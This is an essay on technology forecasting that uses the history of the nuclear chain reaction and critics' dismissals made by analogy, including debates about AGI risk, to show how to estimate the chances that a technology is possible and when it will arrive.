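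Szilard later tried indium, which also failed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work. By then a reasonable person would have put the odds of atomic power in the next decade quite low, but should not have put them near zero, because nobody had tested most of the elements for this property. One of Szilard's patent applications had named uranium and thorium as unstable enough to be worth considering. The German chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that uranium nuclei hit by neutrons might break into several large pieces, but hardly anyone followed it up.

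### The condition in numbers

Suppose that each splitting of a nucleus, or fission, releases ν neutrons on average, and that a share *f* of them cause another fission. Each fission then leads to

*k* = ν × *f*

further fissions. The chain grows if *k* is greater than one and dies out if it is less. If each fission releases 2.5 neutrons, the share that cause another must exceed 1/2.5, or 40%. A small difference in *k* matters enormously, because the number of fissions after *n* steps is proportional to *k*ⁿ. After a hundred steps, a *k* of 1.1 multiplies the reaction almost 14,000 times, while a *k* of 0.9 leaves less than three parts in 100,000 of it.

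The other neutrons either escape through the surface or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. A builder can reduce the escapes by making the pile larger, because volume grows faster than surface, and can reduce the absorption by using purer materials. But nobody can change ν, or the chance that a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron without splitting.

Fermi later said that slightly different numbers "might have made all the difference between possibility and impossibility". In ordinary uranium, about 55% of the slow neutrons that the metal absorbs cause fission. Each fission releases an average of about 2.4 neutrons, a number called ν, so each absorbed neutron yields about 1.3 new ones, which leaves some room for losses elsewhere. If ν had been 1.7, the yield would have been about 0.94, and no pile of ordinary uranium of any size could have sustained a chain reaction. Nobody could calculate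 ν from theory in early 1939, so physicists had to measure it.

### Fission and Fermi's 10%

In the week that Szilard gave up, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin reported that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split in two. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, and even a very slow neutron can start one. Fission therefore met half of Szilard's specification, but nobody knew yet whether the splitting nucleus also released neutrons.

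When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he thought it must release neutrons, because the fragments would be too heavy for their charge. After uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, its nucleus contains 144 neutrons. The heaviest stable isotopes of barium and krypton contain only 132 in total. If the nucleus splits into those two elements, the other 12 neutrons must either turn into protons or escape, and it would be surprising if none escaped.

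Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who had pioneered the bombardment of uranium with neutrons, had just joined Columbia University in New York. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a professor there, to urge Fermi to keep the subject secret. By Szilard's account, Fermi replied "Nuts!" When the two men asked him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" of neutron emission and a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi answered that 10% "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

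Szilard recalled the exchange some twenty years later, so the wording may be off. If it is accurate, "10%" was much more useful than "remote possibility". Someone who heard only the phrase might have imagined one chance in a thousand and gone back to other work. *Failures in technology forecasting?* points out that 10% may not have been a mistake, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, and one forecast can't show whether Fermi's percentages were reliable. Still, 10% looks somewhat low. Szilard's argument made it likely that fission released some neutrons, although a chain reaction also required enough of them to survive. Any estimate from 10% to about 50% would have been reasonable that January.

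The disagreement was short because the test was cheap. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor and rented a gram of radium. He had found in 1934 that beryllium gives off slow neutrons when radium's gamma rays hit it, so he put the radium inside a block of beryllium. Any fast neutrons from a piece of uranium nearby would have to come from fission. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn ran the test at Columbia and saw the fast neutrons in one afternoon.

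### Counting the neutrons

The next question was how many neutrons each fission released. The Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, lists the early results. A team in Paris found 3.5 ± 0.7, Herbert Anderson and Fermi found 2.2, and Zinn and Szilard found 2.3.

The higher count of neutrons per fission was more than one and a half times the lower, but both supported the same main conclusion. To sustain a chain reaction, more than 29% of the neutrons must cause another fission if each fission releases 3.5, and more than 45% if each releases 2.2. Neither share is implausibly high. From the spring of 1939, anyone who followed the physics journals should have thought it more likely than not that some arrangement of uranium would sustain a chain reaction, but should have been much less confident about a bomb.

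The reason was an argument that Niels Bohr had published in February. Natural uranium is mainly a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element with different masses. Bohr concluded that slow neutrons split only the rarer one, uranium-235, which makes up about one atom in 140. The common one, uranium-238, splits only when a fast neutron hits it. Fission neutrons start out fast, but most soon lose too much energy in collisions to split uranium-238, which then absorbs many of them. A lump of natural uranium therefore can't explode, however large.

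This left two routes. One was to slow the neutrons down, because a slow neutron is nearly 500 times as likely as a fast one to split a uranium-235 nucleus it meets. The other was to separate out the uranium-235. By Edward Teller's account, Bohr thought separation would mean turning the whole United States into a factory. The obstacle he described was the scale of the industrial effort, which made a bomb distant rather than impossible.

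### The search for a moderator

Experimenters slow neutrons down by surrounding the uranium with a moderator, a material whose light nuclei take energy from the neutrons that bounce off them. The Columbia group tried water first. They found that the uranium gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, and concluded that the chain reaction would work. The physicist George Placzek told them they were wrong, because water absorbs too many neutrons. Using less water would not help, because the uranium would then absorb more neutrons without splitting.

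Szilard's calculations in July 1939 suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would work much better. Whether it was good enough depended on how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which nobody had measured accurately. He needed about $2,000 worth of graphite to find out. That October a government committee promised $6,000 for uranium and graphite, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026), but Szilard recalled that the money became available only the next spring. In the meantime nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

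The lack of progress that winter was no evidence for or against the idea, because nobody had done the experiment. An outsider might have mistaken it for a sign that the idea was failing. When Fermi measured the absorption in 1940, the result was encouraging, and he and his colleagues kept it secret.

### The Frisch-Peierls estimate

Whether a uranium-235 bomb was practical depended on its critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. In early 1940 most physicists who had considered the question were still thinking of natural uranium. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) describes how Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, took up a French calculation that had put the critical mass in tons. Frisch asked what would happen with pure uranium-235. They calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams, and in March they argued for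 a bomb in a secret memorandum to the British government.

The correct figure for a bare sphere is 46 kilograms, so they were too low by a factor of about 77. Scientists at Los Alamos later used this formula for the critical radius, which shows how so large an error could arise:

*r* = (π/√3) × 1/(*n*√((ν − 1)σfσt)) × 1/(1 + 0.9(ν − 1)σf/σt)

Here *n* is the number of atoms per unit of volume. The cross section σf is the effective target area that a nucleus presents for fission, and σt is the area for all collisions except those that hardly deflect the neutron. With a larger target area, neutrons travel less far before they hit a nucleus, so fewer escape and a smaller sphere is enough. The mass depends on the cube of the radius, which magnifies any error in the inputs.

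Physicists measure these areas in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Frisch and Peierls took σf to be 10 barns, while the modern value for fast neutrons is about 1.2. Mark Chadwick thinks a Paris measurement misled them. It covered every kind of collision in natural uranium, and they seem to have counted every collision as a fission.

James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, noticed the problem. American measurements implied only about 0.4 barns for uranium-235, which would make the critical mass far larger. He suspected that this figure was too low as well, since the nucleus itself has an area of about 1.7 barns, so he had the cross section measured again in Liverpool. Later estimates moved around a good deal:

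| Date | Who made the estimate | Critical mass of bare uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee | 9 kg most likely, 43 kg at worst |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences | 2–100 kg |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, at Los Alamos | 60 kg |
| Modern value | Computer simulation | 46 kg |

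Wartime experiments with partial spheres imply about 51 kilograms, according to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021).

Frisch and Peierls were right that an aeroplane could carry the bomb, which was the most important question in 1940. That was true at both their estimate of 0.6 kilograms of uranium-235 and the correct figure of 46. Their error mattered more for cost, since a factory would have to separate 77 times as much uranium-235 as they had estimated. In the spring of 1940, a reader of the memorandum should have believed that a bomb was probably possible and that the amount of material was uncertain by a factor of a hundred. By October 1941, James Chadwick was telling American visitors that there was a 99% chance of an explosive reaction if someone could supply pure uranium-235, and most of the remaining doubt was about the factories.

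The German physicist Werner Heisenberg never settled on a figure for how much fissile material a bomb would need. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) reports that at different times he mentioned values from ten kilograms to several tons. When he heard about Hiroshima, he doubted the news because he couldn't imagine how the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. Otto Hahn reminded him that he used to say 50 kilograms.

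### The Chicago pile

Fermi meanwhile built test assemblies of graphite and uranium, measured how the number of neutrons fell off inside them, and calculated the *k* that an infinitely large version would have. In the autumn of 1941 it was 0.87, so no pile of those materials could have worked at any size. His team bought purer graphite and uranium and changed the arrangement. By the summer of 1942 *k* had passed one, which meant a large enough pile would sustain a chain reaction. Anyone with access to that result should have been nearly certain of success.

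The full pile, built under the stands of a Chicago sports ground, contained about 350 tonnes of graphite and 40 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide. On 2 December 1942 Fermi had the last control rod pulled out until *k* reached 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled about every two minutes, and he shut the pile down at half a watt. The growth was so slow because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.65%, come out seconds to a minute after the fission. As long as *k* exceeds one by less than that share, the reaction can't keep growing without these delayed neutrons, so people have time to control it.

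Fermi chose the tiny margin above one, since he could have pulled the rod further. The pile proved that a controlled chain reaction works in natural uranium, but not that a bomb would work, because a bomb needs a chain of fast neutrons in nearly pure material. The pile also showed how to make plutonium by the kilogram. The first bomb, which exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, used plutonium.

### Knowing what would change the forecast

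When Hahn found barium in 1938, anyone who had Szilard's condition in mind knew at once why it mattered and what to measure next, while someone who believed that atomic power was "not likely ever" to come had no particular reason to reconsider. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and Szilard expected one, but they agreed on which experiment would decide the matter, so they settled their disagreement within weeks.

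But naming the missing discovery doesn't make it likely. Szilard looked for his element for five years and gave up, and Hahn and Strassmann came across it in an experiment they were doing for other reasons. The discovery cold fusion needs is just as easy to name, and nobody has made it. A forecaster should ask how many places the discovery could still be found in, and how many of them people have searched.

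It also helps to know which results should be appearing. Fermi, in *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, recalls that physicists in the United States privately agreed in 1939 to delay publishing their findings. The agreement broke down when the Paris group published, but from 1940 the Americans kept their work secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for new fission papers and found that the leading researchers had stopped publishing. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin.

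## Judging dismissals made by analogy

In an analogical dismissal, a critic argues that a technology must be absurd or far off because it resembles something else that is. Fermi and Szilard settled their disagreement quickly because they both knew what to measure, but a comparison alone gives nobody anything to measure. Some of these comparisons contain a good argument, but those that don't can sound just as convincing.

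### What makes a resemblance relevant

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy. Two things are alike in some known respects, and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. Someone who dismisses a technology this way argues that it will probably fail because it resembles something that failed.

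Counting resemblances doesn't show how good an argument by analogy is. Among swans, the relation "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of equal length do, because the logical resemblance has nothing to do with gathering. Philosophers have looked for a formal rule that separates good analogies from bad ones, but Bartha (2020) agrees with John Norton that no universal rule exists. A forecaster therefore has to know something about both of the things compared.

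In 1966, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good argument by analogy. The two cases must share observable properties, those properties must be causally connected in the familiar case to the feature being inferred, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Bartha rejects the first condition because physicists often argue well from shared equations. He also thinks the second is slightly too strict, since a strong statistical correlation is sometimes enough. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), he requires a clear connection in the familiar case and some reason to think it could hold in the new one.

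Two questions help in judging a dismissal made by analogy. Did B fail because of the feature it shares with A? And does A differ from B in some known way that would keep it from failing for the same reason?

A dismissal should meet a higher standard than a suggestion. Proposing an experiment on the basis of a weak analogy usually leads, at worst, to a wasted experiment, but if the analogy is used to dismiss the experiment, nobody may find out that it was weak.

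### Newcomb on rain and circles

In 1891 Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to test whether explosions in the sky could cause rain. In his 1901 article, Newcomb remarked that everyone who favoured this trial would have laughed at a plan to raise the tide in New York Harbor with dynamite whenever a large ship had to leave. He thought the two problems were the same kind.

He gave no figures, but a rough calculation supports him. Both plans fail because they need water that explosives can't supply. Raising one square kilometre of harbour by a metre takes a million tonnes of extra water, but an explosion only throws up water that is already there, and it falls back within seconds. An inch of rain over a square kilometre is about 25,000 tonnes of water, and an explosion above dry land supplies none of it. Dynamite couldn't replace natural evaporation either, because evaporating that much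 water from the sea takes about 6 × 10¹³ joules, roughly the energy of 15,000 tonnes of TNT.

One difference that could matter is that a cloud may already hold water that hasn't fallen, whereas a harbour has no extra tide to release. In the 1940s American researchers found that dry ice or silver iodide could make very cold cloud droplets freeze, which can start them falling as snow. Newcomb's comparison still holds because he was writing about bringing moist air to an arid field, but it would have been a bad argument against seeding a cloud already overhead.

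His comparison of flight to squaring the circle is much weaker. The problem was to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. From a given length, these tools can produce only lengths that one could calculate with arithmetic and square roots. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π can't be calculated this way, so the construction is impossible, but only because of the rule about tools. If one may also roll a disc of radius *r* half a turn along a line, it covers a distance of π*r*, from which a compass and ruler can produce the square.

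People who wanted to fly had no such rule to obey and could use any material or engine they could find. In 1901, flight resembled squaring the circle in that it was, in Newcomb's phrase, "long sought and never found". That describes a failure without giving its cause. A long, failed search is some evidence of impossibility if the searchers have tried the likely methods, which is why the failure of so many perpetual motion machines was informative. But for most of the centuries in which people tried to fly, they had neither a light engine nor good measurements of wings, so their failures were little evidence against a machine built with both.

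Newcomb also concluded more generally that inventors do not solve the obvious, long-studied problems. A hundred years earlier, he wrote, the wisest person trying to imagine the future would probably have thought of the flying machine, but not of the steamship, the railway or the telegraph. His examples are poor, because by 1801 John Fitch had already run a passenger steamboat on the Delaware River, horses were pulling wagons along rails at British mines, and France had a telegraph made of signalling towers.

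### Lardner's steamship to the Moon

Kennedy's *The history of steam navigation* reprints a report, from the *Liverpool Albion* of 14 December 1835, of a lecture by the Irish science writer Dionysius Lardner. He called a direct steamship voyage between New York and Liverpool "perfectly chimerical" and said that people might as well talk of going to the Moon. He also said there was no doubt that steamers could reach the United States in stages, from the west of Ireland by way of Newfoundland or, if necessary, the Azores. Collections of bad predictions often include a broader version of his remark, in which a steamship could no more cross the Atlantic than reach the Moon.

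He reasoned that the best ship for the route would be one of 800 tons with engines of 200 horsepower, carrying 400 tons of coal and burning 20 tons a day. With 100 tons kept in reserve, the coal would last 15 days, and at 170 miles a day the ship could travel 2,550 miles.

Liverpool to New York is about 3,500 miles by sea. At Lardner's speed, the trip would take almost 21 days and 412 tons of coal, or 512 tons with the reserve. His ship was therefore short of coal, which is a real reason for a voyage to fail. But it needed only 1.4 times its calculated range to reach New York. The distance to the Moon was about 94 times its range, and a ship could not sail there with any amount of coal. Engineers can often make up a shortfall of 40% by improving a design. Comparing the two voyages obscured that 40% figure, which was the most useful number in the lecture.

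One way to make up the difference was to build a larger ship. If a builder enlarges a hull in proportion, its space for coal grows with the cube of its length, while its resistance at a given speed grows roughly with the square, so its range grows roughly with its length. Larger ships therefore benefited from the same geometry that worked against Newcomb's larger flying machines. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Western*, of about 1,300 tons, on this principle, and in April 1838 she steamed from Bristol to New York, burning 655 tons of coal according to Kennedy. The *Sirius*, about half her size, arrived from Cork a few hours before her, so Lardner had been too pessimistic even about small ships.

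Lardner spent years denying the story. In 1851 he wrote that he had never called a steam voyage across the Atlantic a physical impossibility. That was true, since he had approved of a voyage in stages and limited his objection to "the present state of the steamboat". Scientific American's 1853 article *Scientific Papers* went too far in his defence by saying that he had always thought ocean steam navigation practicable and had doubted only whether long voyages could pay without a government subsidy. But that December The Spectator described a passage from the sixth edition of his book on the steam engine, which warned of "mechanical obstacles" to an unbroken voyage between London and New York. He had called one kind of voyage impracticable with the ships of his day, but the joke about the Moon made people remember it as a claim about all steamships, present and future.

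### Birds in the dark

Albert Einstein's comparison was better than Lardner's. Newspapers reported that at a meeting in Pittsburgh in December 1934, he likened splitting atoms by bombardment to shooting birds in the dark where there are few birds. Nearly every shot misses in both cases, and that was why particle beams couldn't supply power.

The comparison fitted neutrons less well. Unlike a bullet that misses, a neutron inside a thick block of material keeps bouncing from nucleus to nucleus until one absorbs it or it escapes. In the autumn of 1934, Fermi's group in Rome also found that some nuclei are far more likely to capture slow neutrons than fast ones. Physicists could have noticed both differences that year, though neither made up for the energy it took to produce a neutron.

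Szilard's chain reaction, still hypothetical in 1934, differed decisively from Einstein's comparison to shooting birds in the dark, because each nucleus hit by a neutron would release two neutrons that could hit other nuclei. Someone who heard the comparison that year should therefore have accepted it as an argument against particle beams and kept an open mind about other methods.

### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

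The computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman described progress in AI as movement towards the ultimate goal. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the Moon.

Climbing a tree can't get anyone to the Moon because no tree is tall enough. The tallest known tree is about 116 metres high, and the Moon is more than three million times as far away. A climber can improve steadily, reaching a higher branch every day, and still never get there.

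The height a method has reached so far is a bad guide to how high it can go. When Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in March 1926, it rose 41 feet, lower than the top of many trees. Judging by height alone, a forecaster would have ranked rockets behind climbing trees, even though the rocket equation showed that better fuel, more of it and extra stages would take a rocket much further. A climber, however practised, is limited by the height of the tree.

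Dreyfus's comparison is a good objection to treating every improvement as a step towards the goal, but it isn't evidence that a particular method has a ceiling. His case that the AI programs of 1965 had one depends on separate reasons, which would need checking again for each new method. Most of those programs followed rules that people had written, whereas today's leading systems learn from data. Even if he was right about the programs, his own example shows that when one method fails, a goal can still be reached by another, since astronauts landed on the Moon less than four years after his paper came out.

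### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He was dismissing the danger as too remote to be worth anyone's time, not claiming that AGI was impossible.

Overpopulation on Mars isn't worth working on now because nobody lives there and nobody is trying to fill it up. People would also see the problem coming, since a settlement of a thousand people growing at 2% a year would take about 700 years to reach a billion. Ng's comparison of advanced AI's dangers to overpopulation on Mars holds only if those dangers would develop as slowly and be as easy to notice in time.

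Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, criticized the comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). He pointed out that people are already devoting huge resources to making AI more capable. He suggested that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what everyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

Russell's version of the Mars analogy is an improvement because it includes people pursuing the goal. But it also assumes that the danger will arrive all at once, since settlers without air die within minutes. Someone who expects AI systems to improve gradually, with time to correct their faults, would reject the comparison. Ng and Russell disagree about how much warning people will get and how long the safety work will take. Those are the quantities to estimate, and neither version of the Mars analogy helps with them.

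### AGI and Mars colonies in one book

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, criticises several of Silicon Valley's ambitions together in *More Everything Forever* (2025). The Science News review *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* describes the book's target as a single vision, in which superintelligent AI serves a limitless society in space. In the interview *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), Becker says that no science supports the tech billionaires' claims about AI or their claims that settling space is a good idea.

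His reasons for the two conclusions are quite different. In *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, he tells Duran that Mars has too little gravity, too much radiation, no air and poisonous soil. About AGI, he says that nobody has defined it well and that intelligence isn't a single quantity one can simply turn up. He also sees no good reason to assume that a more intelligent machine could build one more intelligent still. His objections about Mars concern human survival, so someone could accept them all and learn nothing about AGI.

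The Mars and AGI projects share supporters. This has no effect on whether either project can work, but it may affect whose forecasts to believe. If Elon Musk keeps missing his dates for Mars, that is a reason to discount his dates for AGI, but not anyone else's.

Becker mostly avoids arguing from the resemblance to religion. When Duran asks whether belief in a technological "singularity", a runaway improvement of machines by machines, is a religion, he answers that it looks like one and is also wrong, but not wrong because it looks like one. His publicity has been written less carefully. Computer Says Maybe's *Fantasy Factory*, a podcast episode with Becker, has "AGI is Scientifically Impossible" in its title, and its blurb lists AI utopias, life on Mars and data centres in space as things that "exist outside the laws of physics". These appear to be the producers' words rather than his.

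Grouping the ideas this way makes it easy to miss that one of them, the orbital data centre, passes the check. A computer in orbit can't cool itself with air or water, but it can radiate its heat away. By the law of thermal radiation, a flat panel at 27 °C gives off at most about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides. A one-megawatt data centre would need about 1,100 square metres of panel, and more if sunlight warmed it. Building one could easily be a foolish way to spend money, but it would break no law of physics.

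### "They said that about flight too"

People who defend a dismissed technology often reply that experts dismissed flight as well. This reply is also an analogy, to a past success instead of a past failure, and it should have to pass the same tests. It compares the new technology to the aeroplane because experts dismissed both. But the aeroplane did not fly because experts had dismissed it, and experts have also correctly dismissed perpetual motion for centuries.

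Newcomb described the usual answer to objections as "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", and said this inference was unsound. He was right about that, even though he was wrong about the aeroplane, since a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that calling a technology a useless toy has no predictive value, and neither does replying that people always say that. He asks instead for a theory of why the technology will or won't get better.

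As an example, Evans compares the Wrights' aeroplane with the Bell Rocket Belt, a rocket pack from the early 1960s that could carry a person for 21 seconds. At first, each could make little more than a short hop. But nothing prevented the aeroplane from improving quickly, and Louis Blériot flew one across the English Channel in 1909. The belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so he calculates that a half-hour flight would take nearly two tonnes of fuel, more than anyone could carry on their back.

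The real figure is far worse, because the belt would also have to hold up its unburned fuel. A rocket that hovers for a time *t* needs a starting mass of e^(*gt*/*u*) times its final mass, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *u* is the exhaust speed. With an exhaust speed of about 1.2 km/s, the ratio is 1.2 for 21 seconds and more than two million for half an hour.

The calculation, however, applies only to a belt that carries all the mass it expels. A jet engine draws most of that mass from the surrounding air, and people have since flown jet packs for several minutes. Evans was right that the rocket belt could not be developed to fly longer, but other kinds of personal flying machine could.

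A theory of improvement can also be wrong. Evans suggested that progress on self-driving cars might have stalled, with the last 10% of the problem taking 90% of the effort and perhaps needing a new kind of invention. The American company Waymo now carries paying passengers in several cities with nobody at the wheel. But because Evans had said what might be missing, readers could tell what evidence would count against him, which they can't do with an analogy like "they laughed at the Wrights".

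### What the famous mistakes prove

Two writers concerned with risks from advanced technology have used the failed dismissals of flight and fission as evidence about experts in general. The philosopher Toby Ord does so in *The Precipice* (2020), and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Ord concludes that when eminent scientists confidently denounce a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of it "but not to bet our lives against it", because their track record isn't good enough.

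Michael Aird, who studied existential risks, replied to Ord and Yudkowsky in *Failures in technology forecasting?*. He agrees with most of their conclusions but thinks the cases support them less clearly than they imply. Szilard thought of the chain reaction the morning after Rutherford's "moonshine" speech because he was reacting to it, so Rutherford was less unlucky than the timing suggests. Fermi's "remote possibility" turned out to mean 10%. Wilbur Wright's "fifty years" may have been a remark made in frustration rather than a forecast. Most people failed to foresee the atomic bomb partly because governments hid the work; even Harry Truman learned of the project's purpose only when he became president.

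Aird also checked the first and last quotations in an unsourced list of sceptical remarks about flight that Yudkowsky had cited. He found support for the first, but for the last he found only pages that repeated it for inspiration.

Aird's main objection is about how the cases were chosen. Ord and Yudkowsky probably picked these four, out of all the forecasts anyone has made about technology, because they fitted the point. Someone looking for four such blunders could find them whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so the cases are almost no evidence of how often experts are right. Aird adds, more speculatively, that if several writers keep returning to the same murky examples, clear ones may be hard to find. The writers may also repeat the same examples because they have read one another.

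Several readers disagreed with Aird in the comments. One argued that Szilard's reaction makes the Rutherford case stronger, because a speech that inspires its own refutation shows how unpredictable technology is. Aird partly accepted this. Another said that an estimate worded so badly that it misleads everyone is, in practice, little better than a wrong one. If specialists who think AGI has a 10% chance call it "remote", or compare it to crowding on Mars, the public can't learn the odds by listening to them. That seems right, although a listener can sometimes ask for the number, as Rabi did.

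Another complaint was that critics can excuse almost any failed forecast by saying that the speaker was joking, exaggerating or hiding something. Most twentieth-century predictions probably have flaws just as bad. This is a fair warning to anyone who discounts failures one at a time, but the same rule would have to apply to the forecasts that came true, and nobody in the dispute had collected those.

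Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied that hand-picked cases can still be informative if they come from a small set. Suppose history contains only a hundred major technological advances, including the aeroplane and the atomic bomb, which both surprised nearly the whole world. Then at least 2% of major advances came as such a surprise. If there were only twenty, the figure would be at least 10%.

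This avoids much of the problem of selection, but Kokotajlo's fraction measures only how often important technologies that arrived were surprises. A forecaster assessing a technology that experts have just dismissed needs to know how often dismissed technologies arrive. That requires counting the ones that never did, because a hundred surprising inventions are compatible with either ten correct dismissals or a thousand.

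Aird is therefore right that the famous cases don't show how often experts go wrong. Ord can still draw his practical conclusion, because it doesn't depend on experts usually being wrong. If a technology could kill a great many people, even a small chance that the sceptics are mistaken justifies some preparation. How much preparation it justifies depends on the size of that chance, which we can't estimate from four anecdotes.

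### Analogies as a source of things to check

Analogies have a much better record when people use them to decide what to test. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including the colour of the light, a crooked path and the ability to melt metals. He knew that pointed rods attracted the laboratory kind, but not whether they would attract lightning. The passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ends with "Let the experiment be made." In May 1752 experimenters near Paris put up a tall iron rod and drew sparks from it during a storm.

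An analogy that turns out to be wrong can still be specific enough to test. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound. If so, the frequencies of the light should have formed the simple patterns that vibrating objects produce. The analogy misled physicists into looking for those patterns for years, but measurements could count against it, and quantum mechanics eventually provided a completely different explanation.

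The Wright brothers looked to birds for mechanisms to copy, rather than to judge whether or how well people could fly. Wilbur watched how buzzards kept their balance and concluded that they twisted the tips of their wings, which gave one side more lift than the other. In the summer of 1899 he built a kite with a five-foot wingspan, attached cords that twisted its wings, and found that he could make it tilt to either side.

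## Putting probabilities on "never" and on "when"

To turn the findings of the earlier checks into numbers, a forecaster needs two quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is physically possible, and let *S*(*t*) be the probability that, if it is possible, nobody has built it by time *t*. *S* starts at 1 and falls over time. The probability that the technology exists by time *t* is then *p*(1 − *S*(*t*)).

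For Orffyreus's wheel, *p* is close to zero, so estimates of *S* hardly matter. Nearly all the disagreement about a ship that carries people to another star is over *S*, since *p* is close to 1.

*S* may never reach zero, because people may never want to pay for the technology. The probability of "never" is therefore 1 − *p*, plus *p* times the level at which *S* settles. Suppose *p* is 90%, and there is a one-in-three chance that nobody would ever build the technology even if it were possible. The probability of "never" is then 10% + 30% = 40%, and three-quarters of that comes from the chance that the technology is possible but never built.

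### The letter in the desk

Suppose that time *t* has come and the technology is still missing. Either it is possible but late, which had probability *pS*(*t*), or it is impossible, which had probability 1 − *p*. The updated probability that it is possible is the first of these as a share of the total:

*pS*(*t*) / (*pS*(*t*) + 1 − *p*)

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied how well people make this kind of update. They asked students to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. After seven empty drawers, *S* is 1/8, because a letter in the desk had one chance in eight of being in the last drawer. The formula gives a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or one third, that the letter is in the desk.

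| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The searcher should grow more doubtful about the desk but more hopeful about the next drawer. We can see why by imagining that the desk has ten drawers, two of them locked, and that the letter is equally likely to be in any of the ten. After seven empty drawers, three remain, and the searcher can open only one of them.

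None of the 61 students who answered the original questions got the numbers right. Thirty-five realised that the chance for the desk falls as drawers turn out to be empty, but only 12 also realised that the chance for the next drawer rises. Most wrong answers came from holding one number fixed. Some students kept the desk at 80% throughout, while others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted ten points from the desk for each empty one. When Falk and colleagues described the desk with two locked drawers to 54 other students, 18 answered correctly, but none of the 54 then solved an equivalent problem about waiting for a late bus.

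The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises only because fewer drawers remain, but in research nobody usually knows how many options there are to try. If a possible technology has the same chance of arriving every year, each year of failure lowers *p*, and with it the overall chance of arrival in the next year. Someone who says "we've tried so much that we must be close" needs a list of what is left to try, like Szilard's untested elements.

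It can also make sense to keep looking for something that doesn't exist. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who chooses among several projects, at most one of which can succeed. If the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, which may never happen. Sensible people still working on a technology is therefore weak evidence that it is possible.

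### Why waiting separates "never" from "later" so poorly

How much a delay should lower *p* depends on *S*, which the forecaster has to supply. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. One forecaster at the time might have given AGI a 90% chance of being possible and, if it was possible, a 90% chance of arriving by 1985. Twenty years of failure should have cut their *p* from 90% to 47%. Another forecaster, who also started at 90% but expected AGI to take centuries, might have given it a 5% chance of arriving by 1985 if it was possible. Their *p* should have fallen by less than one percentage point.

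The optimist could also have concluded that AGI was possible but harder than expected. That would often be more reasonable, because people are usually much less sure of their timetable than the formula assumes. Anyone uncertain about *S* should let the delay change both *S* and *p*, in which case *p* falls less.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a treatment cures some patients and others relapse later. They use a mixture cure model. If *p* is now the share of patients who aren't cured, the share without a relapse at time *t* is 1 − *p* + *pS*(*t*). Suppose that 30% have relapsed when a study ends after five years. Perhaps only those 30% were ever going to relapse, or perhaps everyone will eventually. For any *p* from 30% to 100%, some *S* reproduces the five years of data exactly, so statisticians say that *p* is not identifiable from such data.

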